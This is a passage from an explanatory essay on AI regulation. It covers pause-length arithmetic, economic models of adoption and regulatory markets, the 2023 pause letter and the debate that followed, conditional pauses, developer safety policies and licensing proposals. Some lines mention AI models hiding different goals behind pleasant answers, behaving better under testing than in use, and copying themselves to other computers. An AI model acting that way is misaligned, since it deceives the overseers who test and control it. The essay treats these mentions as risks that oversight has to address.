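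A flexible rule, however, lets firms lobby over every uncertain judgement. Parson describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear. Political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimates, and the fleets overfish. An early AI regulator would face more uncertainty than a late one, and so more of this pressure.

Finally, the regulator may weaken if it has too little to do. If it opens years before any model is dangerous, it may have nothing to refuse. Legislators looking for savings might then cut its budget, and its best engineers might leave for better-paid jobs. An expiry date, which is useful for clearing away bad rules, could also close the regulator just before it was needed. Routine work is probably the best protection. Britain's voluntary licensing body had clinics to inspect from the start, and an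 AI regulator could likewise inspect developers' security and investigate smaller incidents.

### How long a pause would have to be

Some assumed numbers show how much an early start is worth. Let *L* be the time a government needs to build a working regulator, and *W* the warning it gets, from the first clear sign of danger to serious harm. If it starts building only when the sign appears, it needs a pause of

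*P* = *L* − *W*.

If *L* is four years and *W* is one, the pause must last three years, and a six-month pause would cover a sixth of the gap. Four years is a plausible guess. The US drug law of 1938 spent five years in Congress, Britain took seven years to go from the Warnock report to a working authority, and the European Union took more than three to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

If the government starts building the regulator *H* years before the sign appears, the pause shrinks to *L* − *W* − *H* years, or to zero if that number is negative.

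| Head start (*H*) | Pause needed | Share that six months would cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | One sixth |
| 1 year | 2 years | One quarter |
| 2 years | 1 year | One half |
| 3 years | None | No gap left |

In practice nobody knows *W*. Suppose it is equally likely to be one, three or five years. A government that waits for the sign has a one in three chance of finishing in time without a pause, because it succeeds only if *W* is five. A one-year head start doubles that chance, because the government also succeeds if *W* is three. With a three-year head start, it succeeds in every case.

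These calculations assume that each year of pause delays the danger by a full year. If a compute overhang halved that delay, covering the three-year gap would take a six-year pause. Slowing development could also close the gap, since one year of warning would become four if developers worked at a quarter of their present speed.

The length of the warning also depends on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Over four years, it would double about 13 times and grow roughly 10,000-fold, so models that could first do one hour's work would end up able to do about five years' full-time work. The trend might not last, and task length is only a rough guide to danger. But if it did last, a government that drafted rules in the first year of building its regulator would be writing them for very different systems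 from those the regulator faced when it opened.

The same arithmetic applies to warning signs. Suppose a test score first signals danger when models have a tenth of the capability that would be dangerous. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so the government has almost exactly a year. To get four years' warning at this pace, it would have to act on a sign at about one ten-thousandth of the dangerous level, when few people would take it seriously. This is a serious problem for any plan to start building a regulator when test results begin to look bad. It is less of a problem for a conditional pause, which can start as soon as a model fails a test if a body that can order the pause already exists.

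### A model of learning before adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage also grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

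Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If the initial probability is *μ*₀ and a disaster that is coming arrives at an average rate of *λ* a year, then after *t* quiet years the probability that one is still to come is

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀e^(−*λt*)).

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and how much it would then lose.

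Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. They also find that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. This is partly because the damage grows faster too, and partly because very fast growth puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. In sectors with small potential damage, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

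In the paper's worked example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that switch to the new technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

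Those figures are not a reliable forecast for AI. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody gains by switching at once. With the example's numbers, no sector switches under the model's rule for about the first 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which favours waiting. If people learn mainly through use, they learn less during a halt, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that limited experiments might then be worthwhile. They also stress that the right values to put into the model are hugely uncertain.

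The model supports the case for a regulator over a general halt. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and they may adopt in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. A uniform tax slows them down but cannot change the order. A regulator can change it by barring the technology from high-risk sectors until it looks safer and leaving the other sectors free to adopt it. But the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. The model also covers only the use of a technology, so it leaves out a disaster that began during training, before any sector had adopted the system.

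The formula also applies to a regulator that has had no work to do. With the same numbers, four years without incident should lower the estimated chance of disaster only from 20 per cent to 17. Legislators who closed the regulator at that point would be reading far too much into the lack of incidents.

### A model of who does the checking

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study regulatory markets, a different way to keep up with the technology. The government sets targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one to show that they meet the targets. Competition is supposed to make the private regulators better at testing.

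In the model, companies race for a large prize, and those that skip safety precautions move faster but risk disaster. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a company's speed and nobody is checking. Companies are better off as a group if they all take precautions once the risk of disaster exceeds 50 per cent, but competition leads them to do so only when it exceeds about 83 per cent. Between those figures, a good regulator can help by catching unsafe companies and slowing them down.

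Good testing is expensive, however, so private regulators need a reason to invest in it. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay them, using a simulation in which regulators and companies gradually copy whichever strategies do best. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught works badly. Companies behave safely when they see a capable regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing, and regulators stop investing in good testing. It works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. A public regulator could have the same problem as one paid by bounty if legislators set its budget by the number of models it blocked.

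Bova and colleagues find that a regulatory market balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. That result depends on the generous assumptions that companies can see how hard a regulator is trying, and that the government can force every company to hire a regulator and can tell when one has missed something. They also assume that good tests are available to anyone who pays for them. Their simulation has 50 companies and 50 regulators, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. When the risk is low and precautions slow companies down a lot, the market over-regulates. Governments may not know whether they are in that situation, which Bova and colleagues attribute to Collingridge's dilemma.

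Neither model includes the time it takes to build a regulator, so neither can show whether a pause is needed during that time.

### The case for waiting until harm appears

Some people think governments should not try to regulate AI in advance. *Soft Law and Emerging Technology in the States* (Huddleston, 2019) points out that the law's slowness is sometimes a benefit, because it lets a technology develop without undue restrictions. A government that waits can write rules for harms that have happened. It also avoids blocking something useful, a loss that nobody would see.

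The economist Gans gives this view some formal support with a model of research under uncertainty, in which tools that work after the fact often do better than restrictions in advance. The most important is liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it causes. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful, and the government does not have to predict what will go wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans emphasises that the best approach depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits.

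Liability works well when a chatbot gives one customer bad financial advice, since the customer can sue and the company can pay. It works poorly for a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets, because bankruptcy caps what the company can lose. Waiting to regulate also works only if society can recover from the first harm. Parson makes this point about pollution, where regulators started late and caught up, which counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Congress could pass a drug law after one medicine had killed more than 100 people, but it is much less clear that governments could do the same after losing control of an AI system.

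Waiting may still be right for most uses of AI, where the harms are small and reversible. Even then, someone has to notice the harm and find its cause. Los Angeles already had a great many cars when the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced its smog to their exhaust in the 1950s. With AI, much of the evidence is in the developers' records, and a court or legislature with no right to see them could take a long time to notice harm that had already begun.

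## The call for a six-month pause in 2023

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a two-page open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter calls for a regulator as well as a pause.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted every key developer to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue.

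"More powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define exactly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested using the computing power used in a training run as a proxy. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used for GPT-4, so its competitors would have had to rely on outside estimates.

The letter called for developers and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and for outside auditors to check that developers followed them. Any system that followed the protocols was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, as a precedent for this standard, but under those principles AI systems need only pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a small but real chance of causing harm might meet the OECD's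 standard but not the letter's.

The letter also asked developers to help policymakers speed up the governance of AI. Its list of what this required began with "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI" and also included tracking large concentrations of computing power, auditing and certifying systems, and making companies liable for harm. The letter therefore called for both a pause and a regulator.

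Sharma (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted on the text, as saying that the technology moves very fast and governments very slowly, so a pause was needed to let regulation "catch up". In the notation of the first section, the pause was meant to add *P* years (at most half a year) to the deadline while governments spent *B* years building a regulator.

### The policy paper

On 12 April the Future of Life Institute followed the letter with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which makes seven recommendations to governments. The paper says governments can act on them whether or not developers pause.

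One proposal is to set up a national AI agency, following a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek wrote for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The agency would decide which systems were advanced enough to need oversight. It could require their developers to assess the systems' effects on people, and it could audit the results and act on any risks it found. It would also publish general lessons so that customers and other developers knew what to look out for.

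Two more recommendations would have given governments a veto. Developers would need a full risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power, and the chips might alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Accredited outside auditors would also have to certify a powerful general-purpose system before its release. Together these come close to approval regulation, which became a separate dispute later that year.

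The institute also described the pause in three ways within three weeks. In the letter, it asked for at least six months, and in the FAQs, for six months. In the policy paper, developers were to stop, with no time limit, until they had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Who signed, and what happened

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI. By 5 May there were 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Daron Acemoglu and The Anh Han, whose models of regulation appear in the previous section. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Some early signatures were fake, which the institute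 blamed on the letter leaking before the institute was ready to check names.

Many people signed without wanting exactly what the letter proposed. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls the letter a compromise that people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it combined. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, later said the aim in supporting it was to publicise experts' fears and see how people responded.

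No leading developer announced a pause. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, wrote in The Hill's *Six months later, our call to slow AI development* that the companies were still racing to build more powerful systems. Several had accepted that a slowdown would become necessary but could not or would not say when. Aguirre was not a neutral observer. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the letter asked anyone to change. Alexander reports that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big models. If so, a company could have complied with the letter without changing its plans.

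Politicians responded to the call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a forthcoming summit in Britain. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, pointed out in the same document that "No new laws have passed," and the six months ended without a pause or a regulator.

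By September the institute's demands had changed. In March it had asked developers to stop, but Aguirre now wanted an American agency to keep a register of the largest training runs and thought the government should at least be able to trigger a pause.

### The September debate

That same month, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Although many participants had signed the letter, West could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

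| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger | A long halt, because nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI safe |
| Holly Elmore | Public campaigning and protests for a halt |
| David Manheim | A halt on frontier models until a regulator can examine them |
| Thomas Larsen | A regulator with the power to stop development |
| An anonymous researcher at a major AI developer | A conditional pause |
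| Quintin Pope | No rules that concentrate AI in a few large companies |
| Matthew Barnett | Against most kinds of pause, but open to licensing |
| Nora Belrose | No pause |

The objections to the letter's version overlap, but each has a different reply.

### What the time was for

Alexander complained that after the six months, everyone would be more or less back where they started. The institute replied that developers would use the time to agree on how to proceed safely. It admitted in its FAQs that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

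That aim was modest, and the plan for achieving it lacked detail. The FAQs cite the 1974 gene-splicing moratorium as a precedent, but the scientists behind that moratorium had also called for a conference and asked a particular agency to write the rules. The 2023 letter left the safety protocols to developers and independent experts in general, and did not say who would bring them together or when.

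Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubts that safety researchers could use the time well. They learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and during a pause they would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test them on. Belrose argues that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had no general system to study and produced a lot of theory that turned out to be wrong or irrelevant, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction of later research.

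Belrose is also unusually optimistic about training AI systems to have good motives. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and Belrose thinks this makes such training fairly easy. Steven Byrnes and others answered that training may only teach a system to say nice things to the people who have power over it while it keeps different goals, and the debate did not settle the disagreement.

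Even if Belrose is right about research, the argument does little to weaken the case for a pause meant to let regulation catch up. Legislators can draft a law or hire inspectors without a stronger model, though they need more than six months to do it.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

The letter could not compel anyone to pause, and Belrose doubts that governments could have enforced a pause. General AI would be so valuable commercially and militarily that some countries would refuse to sign an agreement and others would sign it and cheat. Companies in a country that had paused could rent computing power abroad, and they would become harder to catch as chips got cheaper.

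Gerald Monroe argued that such a pause was impossible, because many countries had gone ahead and built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that arms treaties had limited the spread of those weapons, and that governments had successfully banned human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. Manheim later conceded to Monroe that a full moratorium would be harder to get than it had seemed, but not that it was hopeless. The bans are not very close precedents, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals and human cloning has no obvious military use.

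The better reply is that a government that monitored data centres could probably find a training run for a model like GPT-4. Such a run took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies make the key components. In 2023 the American licensing rules for these chips covered only exports to certain countries, so they did not help officials find large training runs at home. The objection was therefore sound in March 2023, but it is a reason to build the means of enforcement rather than never to pause.

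In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) considers a US law that would halt training above the level of the best existing models until there was a convincing, scientific way to limit the risks. Karnofsky thinks such a law would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined.

### The jump afterwards

Belrose worries most about the compute overhang, the build-up of better chips during a halt, because it would allow a sudden jump. Belrose thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from jumps of this kind.

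The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum will buy doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *t* years, the same money would buy

2^(*t*/2.5)

times as much. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. After three years it is about 2.3 times, and after six months it is only 1.15 times. Developers would also have spent those six months improving their methods and buying more chips, so the real jump would have been bigger than 15 per cent. Still, on Belrose's own figures this is mainly an objection to long pauses, and the letter asked for a short one.

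Supporters of a long pause usually reply that the limit could be raised in stages. Belrose agrees that this would help, but expects politics to make the process hasty or haphazard, especially once countries outside the pause begin to catch up. Somebody would have to set each new limit and check the models trained under it before allowing the next, and a pause that ended on a fixed date would not give anyone that job.

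### Who would stop

A voluntary pause could give the lead to the developers who care least about safety, because those who care most are the most likely to observe it. The same applies to countries. Belrose adds that the least cautious researchers would join companies in places that had not paused.

The institute responded in its FAQs that all the leading developers would stop together, which would relieve the competitive pressure on each of them. It added that no one would benefit from launching a system that can't be controlled, and that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up.

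The last answer is hard to reconcile with the admission that the work would take longer than six months. A pause long enough for governments to build anything would also have given rival countries time to catch up with the leaders. The only way to avoid this is to slow the rivals too, by agreement or by refusing to sell them chips. *Pause For Thought* notes that this refusal would work only until those countries could make good enough chips themselves.

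### Whether it would end

Barnett feared that a temporary halt would become permanent. The moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground was supposed to be temporary, and so were various bans on genetic engineering. Strict regulation can have a similar effect. Barnett's example is nuclear power, where companies built almost no new plants for decades. An indefinite AI pause would either collapse, releasing a large overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

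Manheim did not believe that countries would keep a policy in place indefinitely after agreeing that it had become irrelevant. Belrose worried that a pause could lead to world dictatorship. Alexander thought this worry silly, because global treaties normally fail by going unsigned or not working. But he did worry about a permanent pause, because he guessed that the chance of AI destroying the world was about 20 per cent, and that the chance of a world without AI ending in disaster or steep decline within a century was over 50 per cent. Bensinger, who already wanted a long halt, was much less troubled by the prospect of a pause that dragged on.

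A pause is more or less likely to become permanent depending on the condition for ending it. A six-month pause with no condition expires after six months. The pause in the institute's policy paper lasts until systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so it could continue for as long as nobody knows how to show that they are.

After the debate, Manheim concluded that the participants disagreed much more in their predictions than in their values. Those who expected AI to be safe opposed a pause, while most of those who expected it to be dangerous were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

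### The conditional pause

A conditional pause makes the decision to stop depend on that kind of evidence. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists a post in favour of the idea by the anonymous researcher. A conditional pause could work like this:

1. Before the next model exists, someone writes down the trigger. It could be the ability to spread copies of itself to other computers without help.
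2. Testers try to get each new model to do this, during training and again before release.
3. If a model succeeds, its developer stops training anything stronger. In the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* proposes, other developers doing related work stop as well.
4. The developer collects evidence that the danger is under control. For example, outside experts might have tried to get around the safeguards and failed.
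5. Someone decides whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, work resumes.

This deals with several of the objections to the letter. The pause has a purpose, which is to fix the problem that the test found, and it has a way to end. Researchers get stronger models to study before it begins. It is also easier to agree to, because nobody has to give up anything until a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and 93 per cent that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The sample is small, and "sufficiently" doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause, which the experts would disagree about.

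The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because models keep improving between tests. Suppose capability doubles every 3.6 months, as in the earlier example, and tests are six months apart. Capability would roughly triple between tests, so the trigger would have to be at about a third of the dangerous level. A conditional pause also acts later than a limit on computing power. A model that fails its test already exists, so someone could steal it or its developer could use it internally.

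If the developer carries out every step of a conditional pause, it chooses the trigger, grades its own test and decides when to resume, and it loses money for as long as it stops. Independent testers could make the results more trustworthy, but they could not make the developer act on them or make its competitors stop. That takes a body with legal power over all of them, so a reliable conditional pause would need a regulator.

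Developers have tried to manage safety without a regulator. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, three days before the six months proposed in the letter would have ended. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

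Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Both of Anthropic's reasons support the case for a regulator, which could have held its competitors to the same rule.

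OpenAI has also pledged to pause if a model reaches "critical", its highest risk level, until it can build better controls. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside safety experts thought an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

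## The proposals for a licensing agency in 2023 and the objections to them

The open letter of March 2023 called for new regulatory authorities but did not include a design for one. Over the next six months, several people proposed designs, most of which centred on a licence that a company would need before releasing a powerful model and perhaps before training one.

On 16 May, a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records that Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms. Altman wanted an agency to license any project above a certain level of capability, a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a product reached 100 million people, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety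 research.

Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel had also called for an international agency for AI. At the hearing, Marcus suggested a neutral global body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but did not propose a threshold or licensing powers for it.

Four more proposals followed. In July, Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors, was published. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law. That month, in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate, Thomas Larsen set out a plan for a federal agency. His group was drafting its own legislation.

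### Which models would need a licence

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) proposed licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" but did not say where the threshold should be. He told the senators that the licence was meant for future systems, not for the capabilities models had at the time. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a lower threshold. Their framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need a licence, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI would therefore have needed a licence immediately under their plan, but not under Altman's.

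Anderljung and colleagues would cover models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because some of the rules have to apply before anyone has tested the model. A company also needs to know before training whether it needs a licence, so they suggest 10^26 FLOP as one possible limit. That is ten times PauseAI's limit, and in 2023 that much computing power alone would have cost about $100 million or more.

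Such a limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering it by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Larsen assumed that the computing power needed to build a dangerous system falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. To keep up, a limit that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to be

10^26 / 2.5^*t*

after *t* years, or about 6 × 10^24 after three.

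Larsen preferred to combine several criteria, including computing power, cost and predicted abilities, and to let the agency change them. Harmless systems, such as weather forecasting models, would go through a fast track. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from Larsen's group, the Center for AI Policy, similarly argued that the law should state specific thresholds and that the oversight body should adjust them as it learns more.

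### What the agency could do, and who had to prove what

Anderljung and colleagues first propose measures less drastic than licensing. Experts would write safety standards, and regulators would get information through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies follow the standards, governments could begin with voluntary certificates, then create an authority that publicly names offenders and fines them. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing makes sense only for the most dangerous work and might have been excessive for the models of 2023.

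To get a licence, a company has to show that it meets the standard, whereas a regulator has to show that the company broke a rule before it can impose a fine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that control over entry to the market is the stronger incentive, because rich technology companies treat fines as a regular expense. For example, if a company has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and the fine is $100 million, the expected cost is $50 million, and the company could easily earn more than that from a major model.

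Russell was the firmest in placing the burden of proof on the provider. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he says a provider must show that its system meets safety criteria before selling it, and adds, "If that's not possible, so be it." Any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people would have to leave the market immediately. Providers would also need a reliable way to shut down a system and every copy of it.

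These rules could have stopped more than the open letter's six-month pause, which would have left ChatGPT in use. A strict regulator might have taken ChatGPT off the market because it had already generated false accusations against real people, including an Australian mayor.

The agency Larsen proposed would have had the broadest emergency powers. It could have ordered a single company to stop and, if the danger were great enough, begun a moratorium on development, which the President and eventually Congress would have had to confirm. It would also have tracked the largest collections of chips so that it knew where to send its orders.

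Senators Blumenthal and Hawley relied partly on the courts in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Under the framework, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Oversight of AI*, people could sue AI companies for harm. It would also make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not shield companies from these suits. The senators also want developers to disclose information about their training data and their models' limitations.

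| Design | Models covered | Strongest power | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Those that could cause severe harm, perhaps above 10^26 FLOP | Refusing a licence to release a model, and perhaps to train it | That it meets the safety standards |
| Altman | Those above an unstated level of capability | Taking a licence away | That the model passes set tests, with independent audits |
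| Marcus | Those for very wide release | Recall | That the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Russell | All AI systems, for the basic safety rules | Removal from the market | That the system meets the safety criteria |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 | Licensing, with audits | Enough to satisfy the oversight body |
| Larsen | Those that meet several adjustable criteria | A moratorium on development | For smarter-than-human systems, a strong argument that they are safe |

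### One model's path through licensing

A hypothetical company wants to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, under rules mostly like those in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Before training, the company tells the agency how large Heron will be, how it will protect the weights from theft, and what it expects Heron to be able to do, based on smaller versions. The agency can demand more detail and may notice that two other companies are planning similar projects. A general pause would stop all three projects, but officials would learn nothing about them from it. If the agency has no power over training, it cannot insist on better security, and a thief could take the weights before the company applies to release the model.

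Halfway through training, outside experts test a saved copy of Heron. They find that it can help design vaccines, but can also predict which changes would let a virus escape immunity from vaccines. The agency can warn the other two companies to look for the same ability. A pause would prevent this discovery, but it would also keep anyone from having the dangerous model. If the agency cannot halt the run, it has to let Heron become more capable while the experts are still working out what they found.

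The company then submits a safety case containing the test results, its planned safeguards, and a record of outsiders' attempts to get around them. If the evidence is weak, the agency can send the safety case back, as Frances Kelsey did with the application for thalidomide. A pause requires companies to produce this evidence only if doing so is a condition for ending the pause. A licence that covers only release would not stop the company from using Heron internally to write software or do research, which it may already be doing.

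The agency's decision depends on what the tests found. Anderljung and colleagues describe four possibilities:

1. If a severe risk is very unlikely, the model needs no extra restrictions.
2. If the tests leave real doubt, the company limits who can get the weights and watches for problems for perhaps 12 months.
3. If only some uses are dangerous, the company adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or limiting how they can retrain the model.
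4. If nobody can reduce a severe risk enough, the company does not release the model and considers deleting it.

Heron belongs in the third group. The agency lets vaccine laboratories use it once they have proved who they are, and approves a harmless competitor without restrictions. A pause could not treat the two models differently. But even if the agency refused Heron completely, the company could immediately start training a larger successor unless the agency also had power over training.

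After release, the company repeats a short risk assessment every three months and reports any incidents, partly because other people keep adding to models. Marcus told the senators about Auto-GPT, software that outsiders built a few weeks after OpenAI released its plug-ins. It gave a model access to the internet and to source code. A pause on training leaves existing models in use without giving anyone the job of monitoring them. An agency can monitor Heron, but it may know nothing about Heron's successor if its powers cover only released products.

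Suppose a criminal then gets past the identity checks. The agency can order the company to withdraw Heron and allow it back once the company has fixed the problem. This works as long as the company hasn't released the weights. But if the fault comes from a training method that every developer uses, withdrawing Heron doesn't affect the models still in training. The agency would need an emergency power like the one Larsen proposed, and using it would start a pause.

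### Whether drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Each part strengthens the other. Because a company needs the regulator's consent, it tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would, and the regulator can dictate how it tests. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision.

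They argue that requiring approval before sale works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, see the tests, and stop people from selling unapproved products. Identifying the product and its maker is harder with AI because customers can alter a model.

Drug tests are also easier to observe than AI tests. Companies register drugs with the FDA before trials, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part, so a trial is hard to hide. An AI company can test a model privately and may not keep detailed records. A regulator might have access to the laboratory but see only some of its tests, or see the original model but not a customer's version. Even if it saw every test, it could misjudge the model because the tests missed a problem or the model behaved better during testing than it would in use. Bank regulators have far more information. They receive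 hundreds of figures from each large bank every quarter, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

The FDA also gets help with enforcement from doctors, who decide who gets a drug, and from insurers, who usually pay only for drugs on an official list. No equivalent profession decides who can use an AI model. The business that offers a model to the public often did not build it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

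Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI in this way may not exist yet, but that governments could help create them. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove bad products, and the power to block them before sale came decades later. Regulators could similarly use registration and reporting rules for AI to learn how to define and test models. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough.

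Russell had already conceded that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence. Critics of licensing ask what an agency would test for in that case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same objection to the US government's vetting of new models in July 2026, complaining that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release.

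An agency could still begin by testing for particular dangers. Altman suggested testing whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers. The agency would have good reason to refuse a model that did, but a model that didn't might still be dangerous in other ways, so passing the test wouldn't show that it was safe. Russell says the same about the basic safety rules.

Other proposals put preparation first. *Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but lists seven things governments should work on before applying it to frontier models, three of them urgently. A later bill from Hawley and Blumenthal took a similar approach. It would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before release, and the Department of Energy would collect data to guide future regulation, as MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

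### Capture and barriers to entry

When the leading company in an industry calls for licensing, people suspect that it wants to keep out competitors. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper itself warns that rules may favour AI companies because regulators need expertise that exists mainly inside those companies. It also warns that licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences, and that a government could abuse its control over AI for narrow political ends.

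The paper's remedies include consulting many groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making them wait before working for a company they regulated. Larsen wanted the agency's head to report publicly on any disagreement with its independent licensing judges, and wanted a separate office to advocate for the public. These measures would probably help, but they would not make officials less dependent on the companies for information.

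Altman's support did not last. By May 2025 he was asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, because a company with that aim would have had good reason to keep asking for them. It also suggests that a government should not build an agency that depends on the industry's continued support.

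The objection that licensing creates barriers to entry is weaker at first, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing power can probably afford to apply for a licence. But if the limit above which a licence is required fell by a factor of 2.5 a year to keep up with better algorithms, the computing power for a run at the limit would cost only about $6 million after three years, even at 2023 prices. The rule would then cover far more companies and perhaps some universities.

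Anderljung and colleagues suggest options including subsidies for smaller developers and an exemption for any model likely to perform worse than one that has already proved safe. The exemption would reduce the agency's workload as evidence accumulated, but a model that is weaker overall can still have a new ability because its developer used different data or a different method.

### Whether existing law is enough

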